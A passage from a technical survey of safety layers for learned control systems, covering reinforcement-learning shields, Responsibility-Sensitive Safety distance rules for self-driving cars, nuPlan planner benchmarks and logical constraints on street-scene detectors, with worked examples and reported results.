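| 2 | 96 or 97 litres, valve must stay open for 2 more seconds | 2 litres, valve must stay closed for 2 more seconds |
| 3 | none | none |

When the level is 98 litres and the valve is locked open for another second, the controller cannot close it, and the level may reach 100. When the level is 96 litres and the lock has two seconds left, the level may rise to 98 with one second left, a state that was marked as dangerous in round 1. Round 3 adds no dangerous states because the controller always has a safe action when the valve is free to move.

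Suppose the valve is closed and free to move at 94 litres. Opening it could bring the tank to 96 litres with two seconds left before it can close again, so the shield blocks this action. At 93 litres, the worst case is 95, 97 and then 99 litres, after which the controller can close the valve, so the shield allows opening. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank within three seconds, so the shield allows closing only from 4 litres upwards. Alshiekh and colleagues obtain the same limits, 93 and 4, from the full game, which has 602 states.

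They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation whatever the agent does next. An intervention can still be unnecessary in the real tank, for example when plenty of water is flowing out.

### Offering safe actions or correcting a chosen one

Designers can place a shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent, called a pre-shield, gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, notes that several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list, but support for one can be difficult to add to other algorithms.

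A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe, which works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. The agent can also rank several actions so that the shield can choose the first safe one. During training, designers must decide how to assign the reward after a correction. If they assign it to the rejected action, the agent can come to rely on the shield, as it can with a safety filter. Penalizing the rejected action discourages this, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

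### Learning with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, a robot had to visit coloured areas of a 9 × 9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In another, a car learned to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Each of these two shields took about two seconds to compute. In a third setting, a water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

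A shield can also lead to a worse policy. On a larger grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for the shield's corrections found the best path. Shielded agents that proposed a single action or received penalties learned a worse path.

The fourth setting was Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield didn't change the score, but it prevented every violation of the two rules. The agent had only the screen images, whereas the shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real robot has no such source of correct values, so the experiment leaves out the perception errors that would affect a shield in use.

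Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone that delivers packages while a second drone may be in its way. They computed the shield as if the second drone were actively trying to collide. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

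### When the model leaves out a transition

All these guarantees hold only for the abstraction. Suppose a new pump raises the pressure in the tank's supply pipe, so that up to 3 litres can flow in per second. At 93 litres the shield still allows the valve to open, and three seconds later the level may be 102. The synthesis program worked correctly, but its model lacked the transition from 93 to 96 litres in one second. In terms of Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the shield is an imperfect second channel even though its code has no bugs.

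Alshiekh and colleagues' construction makes this worse. If an observation contradicts the abstraction, the game moves to a state that counts as won, because the controller only has to succeed in environments that match the abstraction. Every action counts as safe in that state, so the shield stops blocking actions once the abstraction has proved wrong. Engineers can avoid this by treating the contradiction as an alarm and switching to a fallback. If the alarm came at 96 litres, the fallback could still prevent the overflow by closing the valve immediately, though this would break the three-second rule.

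Adding every conceivable failure to the abstraction can make shielding impossible. If the model allows the valve to stick open forever, the opponent can win from any state, because the controller must eventually open the valve to keep the tank from running dry, and the opponent can then jam it until the tank overflows. $W$ is then empty, so no shield exists. Engineers therefore have to decide which failures to leave out, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. In the abstract of a lecture, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate model of the environment the central assumption of shielding.

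### Shields that allow a small risk

Engineers can instead keep rare failures in the model and give them probabilities, which makes the model a Markov decision process, like the one used to design the ACAS Xu tables. For each action, a probabilistic shield calculates the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This number of steps, called the horizon, has to be finite because even a tiny risk at every step makes an eventual violation almost certain.

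Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot\mathit{risk}(a)\le\min_{a'}\mathit{risk}(a').$$

With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 4% when the safest action has a risk of 2%, and 80% when it has a risk of 40%. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it sets no fixed upper limit on the risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe a simpler rule that allows an action only if its risk is at most a fixed number $\varepsilon$.

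The risk threshold $\varepsilon$ does not limit the risk of a whole mission. Suppose a drone can take a shortcut at each of 20 steps, each shortcut has a 1% risk of a crash, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The shield calculates the risk of each shortcut as if the drone will fly as safely as possible afterwards, so it allows all 20. A drone that takes them all has a $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, chance of crashing.

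Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the agent collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. The agent gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for being caught. They used a horizon of 10 steps and loosened the threshold whenever the agent stopped making progress. The scores and win rates are for the 300 training episodes.

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
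|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 61 minutes | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent rarely or never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, they shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where forklifts most often met. The share of successful episodes rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight.

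Könighofer and colleagues tested different values of the permitted risk $\varepsilon$ on a drone that the wind had a 5% chance of pushing off course at each step. Lower values led to fewer violations. With $\varepsilon$ at 3% or 5%, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, it had to fly all the way around. The drones allowed a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk.

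### Limiting the total risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields that check actions as the agent proposes them cannot, in general, both keep the total risk below a limit and allow every policy that respects that limit.

Suppose a robot is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and one that always causes an accident, and the permitted total risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the dangerous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always causes an accident. When the robot proposes the dangerous action in room 1, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in room 2. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

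Heck and colleagues build shields that start by allowing only the safest actions and use recorded behaviour to add others, as long as the worst case stays below the limit. These shields are safe and become more permissive over time, but they can need a lot of recorded behaviour. Updating the shield between episodes is safe, but updating it after every step can allow an unsafe policy, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself.

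Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield the missing information. Their agent has a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed. With each action, it specifies how to divide the remaining budget among the states that may follow. The robot would have to assign the budget to room 1 or room 2 before it learned where it was going. The shield can then allow every safe policy without contradicting Heck and colleagues' proof, because the agent specifies its plans for both rooms.

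### Learning the probabilities from data

A probabilistic shield needs probabilities, which are often estimated from data. Jansen and colleagues estimated theirs by counting how often the Pac-Man ghosts moved in each direction in small mazes. The shield's guarantee therefore depends partly on statistical evidence, which the shield was supposed to supplement.

For example, if a drone has passed a wall 100 times without a crash, the observed crash rate is zero, and a shield that uses this figure will always allow the manoeuvre. But by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each unknown probability with a range that contains it with high confidence, and their shield assumes the worst value in each range.

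With a budget of 5% and a worst case of 3%, the shield allows one such pass but blocks a second, because two passes could have a total risk of 5.9%. More data makes the shield less restrictive. After 1,000 passes without a crash, the worst case falls to 0.3% and the same budget allows 17 passes. A real model contains many such probabilities, which must all lie within their ranges at the same time, so each one needs more data than this example suggests.

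In experiments, shields based on ranges of probabilities kept agents safe in environments whose true probabilities were unknown, and the agents earned more reward as the data grew. Shields based on single estimates sometimes allowed violations of the safety requirement. But the ranges are still statistical estimates, so samples from calm days don't give a valid range for a storm.

### Acting on incomplete observations

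The calculations so far apply when the shield receives the exact state. If it doesn't, it can track every state that fits the observations and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the tank's gauge shows only bands of five litres. At a reading of "90 to 94", the level could be 94, so the shield has to block opening even if the tank really holds 90 litres. If the reading changes to "95 to 99" within one second, the shield can narrow the level to 95 or 96, because it cannot rise by more than 2 litres in that time.

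Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, report that keeping a list of the states the agent might be in also helps it learn, because the list summarises what has happened so far. For tasks in which the agent must eventually reach a goal, their shield ensures that it will, but not within any set number of steps. They warn that the agent may violate the specification if the model's transitions differ from the real ones. If a sensor is wrong, the true state may not be on the list.

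### The growth of the state space

The time to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to the number of states, but that number soon becomes unmanageable, as it does for an aircraft's recoverable set. On a 100 × 100 grid, one drone has 10,000 possible positions, and three drones have a trillion combinations. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) deals with shields for robots whose positions and movements are continuous, so their states cannot be listed.

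The best way to reduce the number of states in a model is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. The full model of one PAC-MAN maze has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because it records which dots are left. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, reduces this to about $10^{12}$.

Other ways to reduce computation weaken the guarantee. Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results. But the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another, so the combined estimate can be too low. This and the short horizon may have contributed to the poor results with several ghosts.

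A coarser abstraction can keep the guarantee but makes the shield more restrictive. If the tank's model recorded the level only in bands of ten litres, it would need about 60 states instead of 602. But it would have to assume that the level could rise a band every second, since 79 litres can become 80. In the model, opening the valve for three seconds at 70 litres could then take the level through the 80s and 90s to an overflow. The shield would therefore block opening the valve from 70 litres upwards instead of from 94, although the level in the real tank could rise by only 6 litres in that time.

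## Safe-distance rules around learned driving software

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses a few distance formulas, which a car applies to each nearby road user separately. A shield, by contrast, needs a model that lists every relevant state, and nobody can write such a list for city traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules apply to any software that plans the car's path, including a neural network.

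### Never causing a crash

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can avoid such situations altogether only by staying in the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, rather than one that is never in a crash.

Their idea of fault comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts usually decide what was reasonable after an accident. RSS fixes it in advance with numbers, such as the hardest braking that a driver has to expect from the car in front. It formalises five rules:

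- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

If all road users followed these rules and the assumptions behind them held, there would be no crashes. On real roads the guarantee is much weaker, because it limits only the crashes for which the car is to blame. A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light has complied with RSS, but its passengers may still be injured.

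### The following distance

The first rule requires a gap large enough for the rear car to stop even if the front car brakes suddenly. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating when this happens, continues to do so during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+ .$$

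Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's largest acceleration during the response time, $a_{\text{own}}$ is the least braking it will then apply, and $a_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. During the response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs $21^2/8 = 55.1$ metres to stop, while the front car needs $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. At 20 m/s this is a gap of about two seconds, and Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* compares the formula to the two-second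 rule of thumb for human drivers.

The result depends heavily on $a_{\text{front}}$, which the rear car cannot measure. The next table changes only this value and assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
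| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| no limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

With no limit on the front car's assumed braking, the rear car has to assume that any moving car could stop instantly, and the lane carries about a third less traffic than with a limit of 8 m/s². A limit of 6 m/s² lets more cars through, but the proof no longer applies if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the formula's worst case, the rear car would hit it at about 8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what one driver may assume about another. They also expect different values for wet or icy roads, and for robotic cars, which can react faster than people.

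### Why the proper response prevents a collision

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance, and the rear car must then follow the proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds it may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{accel}}$. After that it must brake at no less than $a_{\text{own}}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not start moving while the situation is dangerous.

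The proof relies on the fact that the gap always becomes dangerous before a collision can happen. At that moment the gap equals the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room for the proper response, so the rear car either restores a safe gap or stops without touching the front car. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous again. Like a recoverable set in flight, the safe distance marks the last point at which braking is sure to work, but here the proof also depends on what another driver does.

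RSS defines a safe sideways distance similarly, and a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the road and sideways. The distance that became unsafe last determines who has to respond. Suppose a car changes lanes 20 metres ahead of another, both at 20 m/s. The gap along the road was already too short, but that was harmless while the cars were in different lanes. The sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the car changing lanes must stop moving over. If it carries on, the fifth rule requires the other car to brake or swerve, provided it can do so without causing another crash.

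A car checks each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they required a car to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently proves, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof doesn't cover sideways movement. The paper also compiles the proven model into code for testing in simulation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for expressing its rules in equations of motion instead of logic, which makes it impossible to derive what the rules imply together. It restates the rules as obligations and permissions.

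### Applying the rule to a learned planner

Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, and its learned planner proposes accelerating to 22 m/s. At that speed the safe distance is 52.4 metres, so the proposed path leads into a dangerous situation. A checker could wait until the gap becomes dangerous, then override the planner's command and, after half a second, brake at 4 m/s² or more. It could also reject the path immediately and request another, which would make the ride smoother.

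The checker uses only positions, speeds and the road layout, so engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof, as they can with a Simplex backup. But if the perception software reports a 45-metre gap that is really 30 metres, the checker will approve a path that breaks the rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately and propose that at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They claim that with this redundancy, about $10^5$ hours of recorded data are enough to support a fatality probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, $10^5$ hours without a failure support a failure probability of about $3\times10^{-5}$ per hour for each subsystem, and multiplying the two probabilities gives about $10^{-9}$. Littlewood and Rushby warn against this multiplication because it assumes the subsystems fail independently. If heavy rain degrades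 both, the true probability of a fatality could be far higher, so the claim about perception is less secure than the proof about distances.

### Planners on the nuPlan benchmark in 2023

A checker can make a bad planner safe, but the car must also reach its destination. Researchers have compared learned and rule-based planners mostly on nuPlan, a simulator that recreates 15-second traffic scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its closed-loop tests, the planner controls the car and receives a score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to speed limits. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score for that scene to zero. The other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or react to the car by following a simple rule.

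*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, beat every learned planner tested. The formula scored 76 with replayed traffic and 77 with reactive traffic, while the best learned planner scored 73 and 72.

Their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, did much better, with 93 and 92. It combines five target speeds with three lane positions to generate 15 candidate paths, simulates each for four seconds and picks the best-scoring one. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

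They also built a hybrid that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but the win is weak evidence for learned driving. The hybrid's learned part changed only the path beyond the next two seconds, which the simulator's controller ignores, so the hybrid drove exactly as PDM-Closed did. The challenge also rewarded planners for predicting where the human driver had gone, and on this measure the hybrid scored 84 and PDM-Closed 42.

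The test also favoured rules. PDM-Closed received a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and its scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's own. PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes.

### What changed by 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on the same 1,118 scenes. *CaRL* (2025) trained a planner by reinforcement learning with a simple reward, and the planner came within two points of PDM-Closed's score. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combined PDM-Closed with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some rule-based post-processing, and compared the result with published scores.

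| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | not given | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive\* | learned with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | learned and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW was trained by driving against copies of itself in simulation, without any of nuPlan's data, yet it beat PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The combined planner still scored highest, but by only 0.4 points.

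These scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule-following vehicles with learned ones that behave more like human drivers, and they report that this traffic shows the advantages of learned planners in complex scenes more clearly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites Hagedorn and colleagues, who made a similar change and found that planners' scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking. That paper also identifies a bias in the nuPlan score against planners that do not imitate people. Some parts of the score compare the car's path with the recorded human one, so a planner can lose points for driving differently even if it drives well.

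Every kind of planner does worse in rare situations. On interPlan, which has 80 unusual scenes with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians, PDM-Closed scored 41, FlowDrive\* 44 and Mosaic 54. *RAD-LAD* (2026) cautions that such tests partly measure the design limits of PDM-Closed, and reports that a rule-based planner able to replan its route does significantly better. PDM-Closed's poor results on rare scenes are therefore weak evidence against rules in general.

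### How much the checker contributes

Le Large and colleagues also measured the effect of the checker in Mosaic, which takes one path from each of two planners. The checker rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds if the other vehicles kept their speed and direction. A scoring function then picks the better remaining path. If neither passes, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

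Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions in the 1,118 reactive scenes with the checker and 40 without it. FlowDrive\* alone with the same checker had 15 and PDM-Closed alone had 17, so the second planner didn't make the car any safer. It did improve the driving score, because the car could often choose a better path. Both planners failed the check in only 0.12% of time steps, so emergency braking was rare.

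With their original checks, the two planners caused 25 collisions each. The shared checker did better because it worked at all speeds and braked about twice as hard. Le Large and colleagues attribute 12 of the 16 remaining collisions to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin just before an unavoidable crash. The other four happened because a vehicle changed speed or direction, or because the recorded positions contained errors.

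This checker is weaker than RSS in one respect, because it assumes that the car in front will carry on as before, whereas RSS requires enough room for that car to brake suddenly. The fall from 40 collisions to 16 is therefore statistical evidence, not proof, that a simple check helps in these scenes.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reverses the usual roles. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed drives in routine situations, and a learned policy takes over when all 15 of the planner's candidate paths would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. This helps when the cautious planner would otherwise get stuck. As a safety argument, it is the opposite of Simplex, because the component with the weakest guarantees takes control in situations the rules can't handle.

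### Rule-based planners with learned perception

All the nuPlan results assume perfect perception. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) removed that assumption by replacing only the planner in UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a driving path. UniAD's perception still supplied the detected objects, their predicted movements and the road area. Look tested 16 textbook planners this way on 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images.

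UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven lower. The best, which searches for a drivable path around obstacles and then optimises the car's movement along it, scored 41.8. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times.

The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's own planner when another car steered straight at it. UniAD's perception did not predict the turn, so checking the planned path against those predictions could not help. In the cases where the textbook planner did worst by comparison, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was hit.

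UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused those crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not establish whether perception or planning was the cause. Replacing UniAD's planner with explicit rules therefore prevented only a minority of the crashes.

The comparison covers only one end-to-end model, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to get around obstacles than on a real road.

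### Company claims and independent evidence

Carmakers and robotaxi operators describe similar layers in their systems. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model in its robotaxis proposes paths, and a separate onboard validation layer verifies them. Jones reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) that Waymo published this account after several deadly incidents involving pets.

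Waymo (2026) describes the layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every proposed path. This description doesn't establish that the layer applies explicit rules. If it is a neural network, it may fail in the same situations as the planner, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound would be of little use.

Mobileye has published its proposed rules, called RSS, and states in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* that a car which applies them to any driving software "will never cause an accident". That follows from the proof only if the perception is correct and other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Mobileye also expects such cars to be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers, but this is not a measured rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident with a human driver at about $10^{-6}$ per hour,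 so demonstrating a thousandfold improvement for fatal accidents would take 3 billion hours of driving without one.

Other companies rely mainly on end-to-end learning, in which a single learned system goes from sensor data to driving decisions. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* mentions the British company Wayve, which is developing such a system for assisted and automated driving. In the purest version, the system turns pixels directly into steering commands. A distance rule can't be applied to that version unless engineers also extract the positions of other cars from the network or measure them with separate sensors. Look could replace UniAD's planner because UniAD outputs the objects it has detected.

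Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is a reasonable engineering concern, but Waymo also has a commercial interest in raising it, because newer rivals could catch up much faster if better AI alone were enough.

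Waymo's cars have covered 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios, or about 6.7 million hours at an average of 30 mph. Even if nobody had died in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the fatality rate of about 1 per 2.2 million hours. That is about half the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote, but several hundred times their target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. The record also covers the whole car, so we can't tell from it how many crashes the validation layer prevented. The experiments by Look and by Le Large and colleagues do isolate the effect of explicit rules, but they tested research planners in simulators, not the software in Waymo's or Mobileye's cars.

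### Traffic law in machine-readable form

Safe-distance rules cover only a small part of what the law requires of a driver. In 2026, Forvia Hella's software venture Ignite and Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies announced a project to translate traffic laws into rules that a computer can apply. Forvia Hella is a car-parts supplier. The project uses RDFox, a knowledge graph database that stores facts as links between things and applies rules to derive new facts.

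For example, the graph might record that the car is in lane 2, that lane 2 has a solid line on its left, and that the planner proposes moving left. A rule against crossing solid lines then marks the proposal as a violation, and an engineer can trace the verdict to the rule and these three facts. Larkin (2026), in *A Complement to Machine Learning—Not a Replacement*, describes this as a reasoning layer that continually checks a learned system's proposed behaviour. Because traffic law differs between countries, the partners hope to save developers from recoding the rules for each market. They also expect the records to serve as evidence for European type approval. These are the partners' own claims for software that so far runs in simulation.

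Traffic rules also conflict. Mobileye's fifth rule allows a car to swerve into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks lane-marking rules. A checker that treated every rule as absolute would forbid the swerve. RSS also contained contradictions where two roads with different shapes merge, because the proper response to a car on one road could be to go straight while the response to a car on the other was to follow the curve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to add rules about which road has priority.

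One remedy is to rank the rules so that the car breaks the less important one when two conflict, as the rulebook-aware planner from 2026 does. But a ranking alone can produce absurd results. Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line and the opposite lane is empty. If obeying road markings always ranks above making progress, the car waits behind the van until it leaves. If progress ranks higher, the car may cross solid lines whenever traffic is slow. Engineers therefore need to add an exception for blocked lanes and define "blocked" precisely enough to exclude a van waiting at a traffic light.

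A rule also applies only when the car has recognised the situation that the rule covers. The partners cite cases in which autonomous vehicles drove into flooded roads. An engineer can easily write a rule against entering deep water, but the rule has no effect if the perception software classifies the water as wet asphalt.

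## Logical requirements on what a vision system reports

Engineers can also apply rules to the perception software's reports. For example, a correct report never labels a traffic light as both red and green at once, or the same object as both a bus and a pedestrian. A program can check a report for such contradictions without analysing the image.

### Writing 243 rules for street scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents rules of this kind for an existing dataset of 22 street videos, each about eight minutes long. Human annotators had drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and given it labels from a list of 41. Ten labels name the agent (such as "pedestrian" or "bus"), 19 describe what it is doing, and 12 describe where it is.

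Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and then kept only those that every annotated box in the dataset satisfied, which left 243. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels on the same box, such as red and green. Most of the others limit which agents can do what, for example "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". Two rules require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

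The 41 labels allow $2^{41}$, or about 2.2 trillion, combinations, and the rules permit only about 5 million of them.

Because of the last selection step, the rules describe the dataset's annotations, which can differ from real streets. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some annotations mistakenly broke it. They kept the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and amber at once, although British lights show both together just before green, so a detector that correctly reported both would break the rule. Engineers would have to compare such a list with real streets as well as the dataset before using it as a safety requirement.

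### How often detectors broke the rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six detectors that were state of the art in 2022. A detector gives each label a number between 0 and 1 and reports the label if the number exceeds a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. All six detectors reported some traffic lights as both red and green. The most accurate detector broke more rules than the least accurate one.

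The 90% figure probably includes many incomplete reports as well as contradictions. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, because it has neither an agent nor a location, and most predictions broke roughly two. At high thresholds, where the system reports few labels, unlabeled boxes may account for much of the total.

These results are also four years old, and all six detectors used ResNet-50, an image network that is small by current standards. The results show that training on rule-abiding examples did not teach those detectors the rules, but they don't give a violation rate for current models.

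### Adding a penalty to the training

The first remedy is a soft constraint. During training, developers add a penalty that grows as the network's outputs move further from satisfying the rules. Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so they replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic.

Suppose a detector scores a traffic light $r = 0.9$ for red and $g = 0.6$ for green. The rule is "not red or not green", and its two parts are true to degrees $1-r = 0.1$ and $1-g = 0.4$. Fuzzy logic has several ways to calculate "or", and the penalty is one minus the result.

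| Version | "$a$ or $b$" | Truth of the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\max(a,b)$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(a+b,1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | $1-(1-a)(1-b)$ | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Giunchiglia and colleagues add up the penalties for all 243 rules, multiply the sum by a weight $\alpha$ and add the result to the usual training error.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) uses probabilities instead. It treats the outputs as independent probabilities and adds up the probability of every combination of labels that satisfies the rule. Here these are neither colour (0.1 × 0.4), only red (0.9 × 0.4) and only green (0.1 × 0.6), which together make 0.46. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this sum:

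$$L = -\ln(1-rg) = -\ln 0.46 \approx 0.78.$$

If training lowers $g$ to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.09.

Neither kind of penalty depends on the correct answer, so developers can also apply both to unlabelled images, but the penalties cannot favour the true colour. In the example, the Gödel penalty equals the smaller output, which is the one for green, so training on an unlabelled image lowers that output even if the light is green.

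None of the three fuzzy penalties significantly reduced the share of predictions that broke a rule. One reason may be that a prediction can have a low penalty and still break a rule. For example, with a reporting threshold of 0.4, outputs of 0.45 for both colours have a Łukasiewicz penalty of zero, but the detector still reports both.

The penalties improved accuracy, especially when labelled data were scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a ROAD-R detector on different shares of the labelled videos. They measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 100 that counts a detection only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

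| Labelled data used | No penalty | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| 50% | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| 100% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 33.3 |

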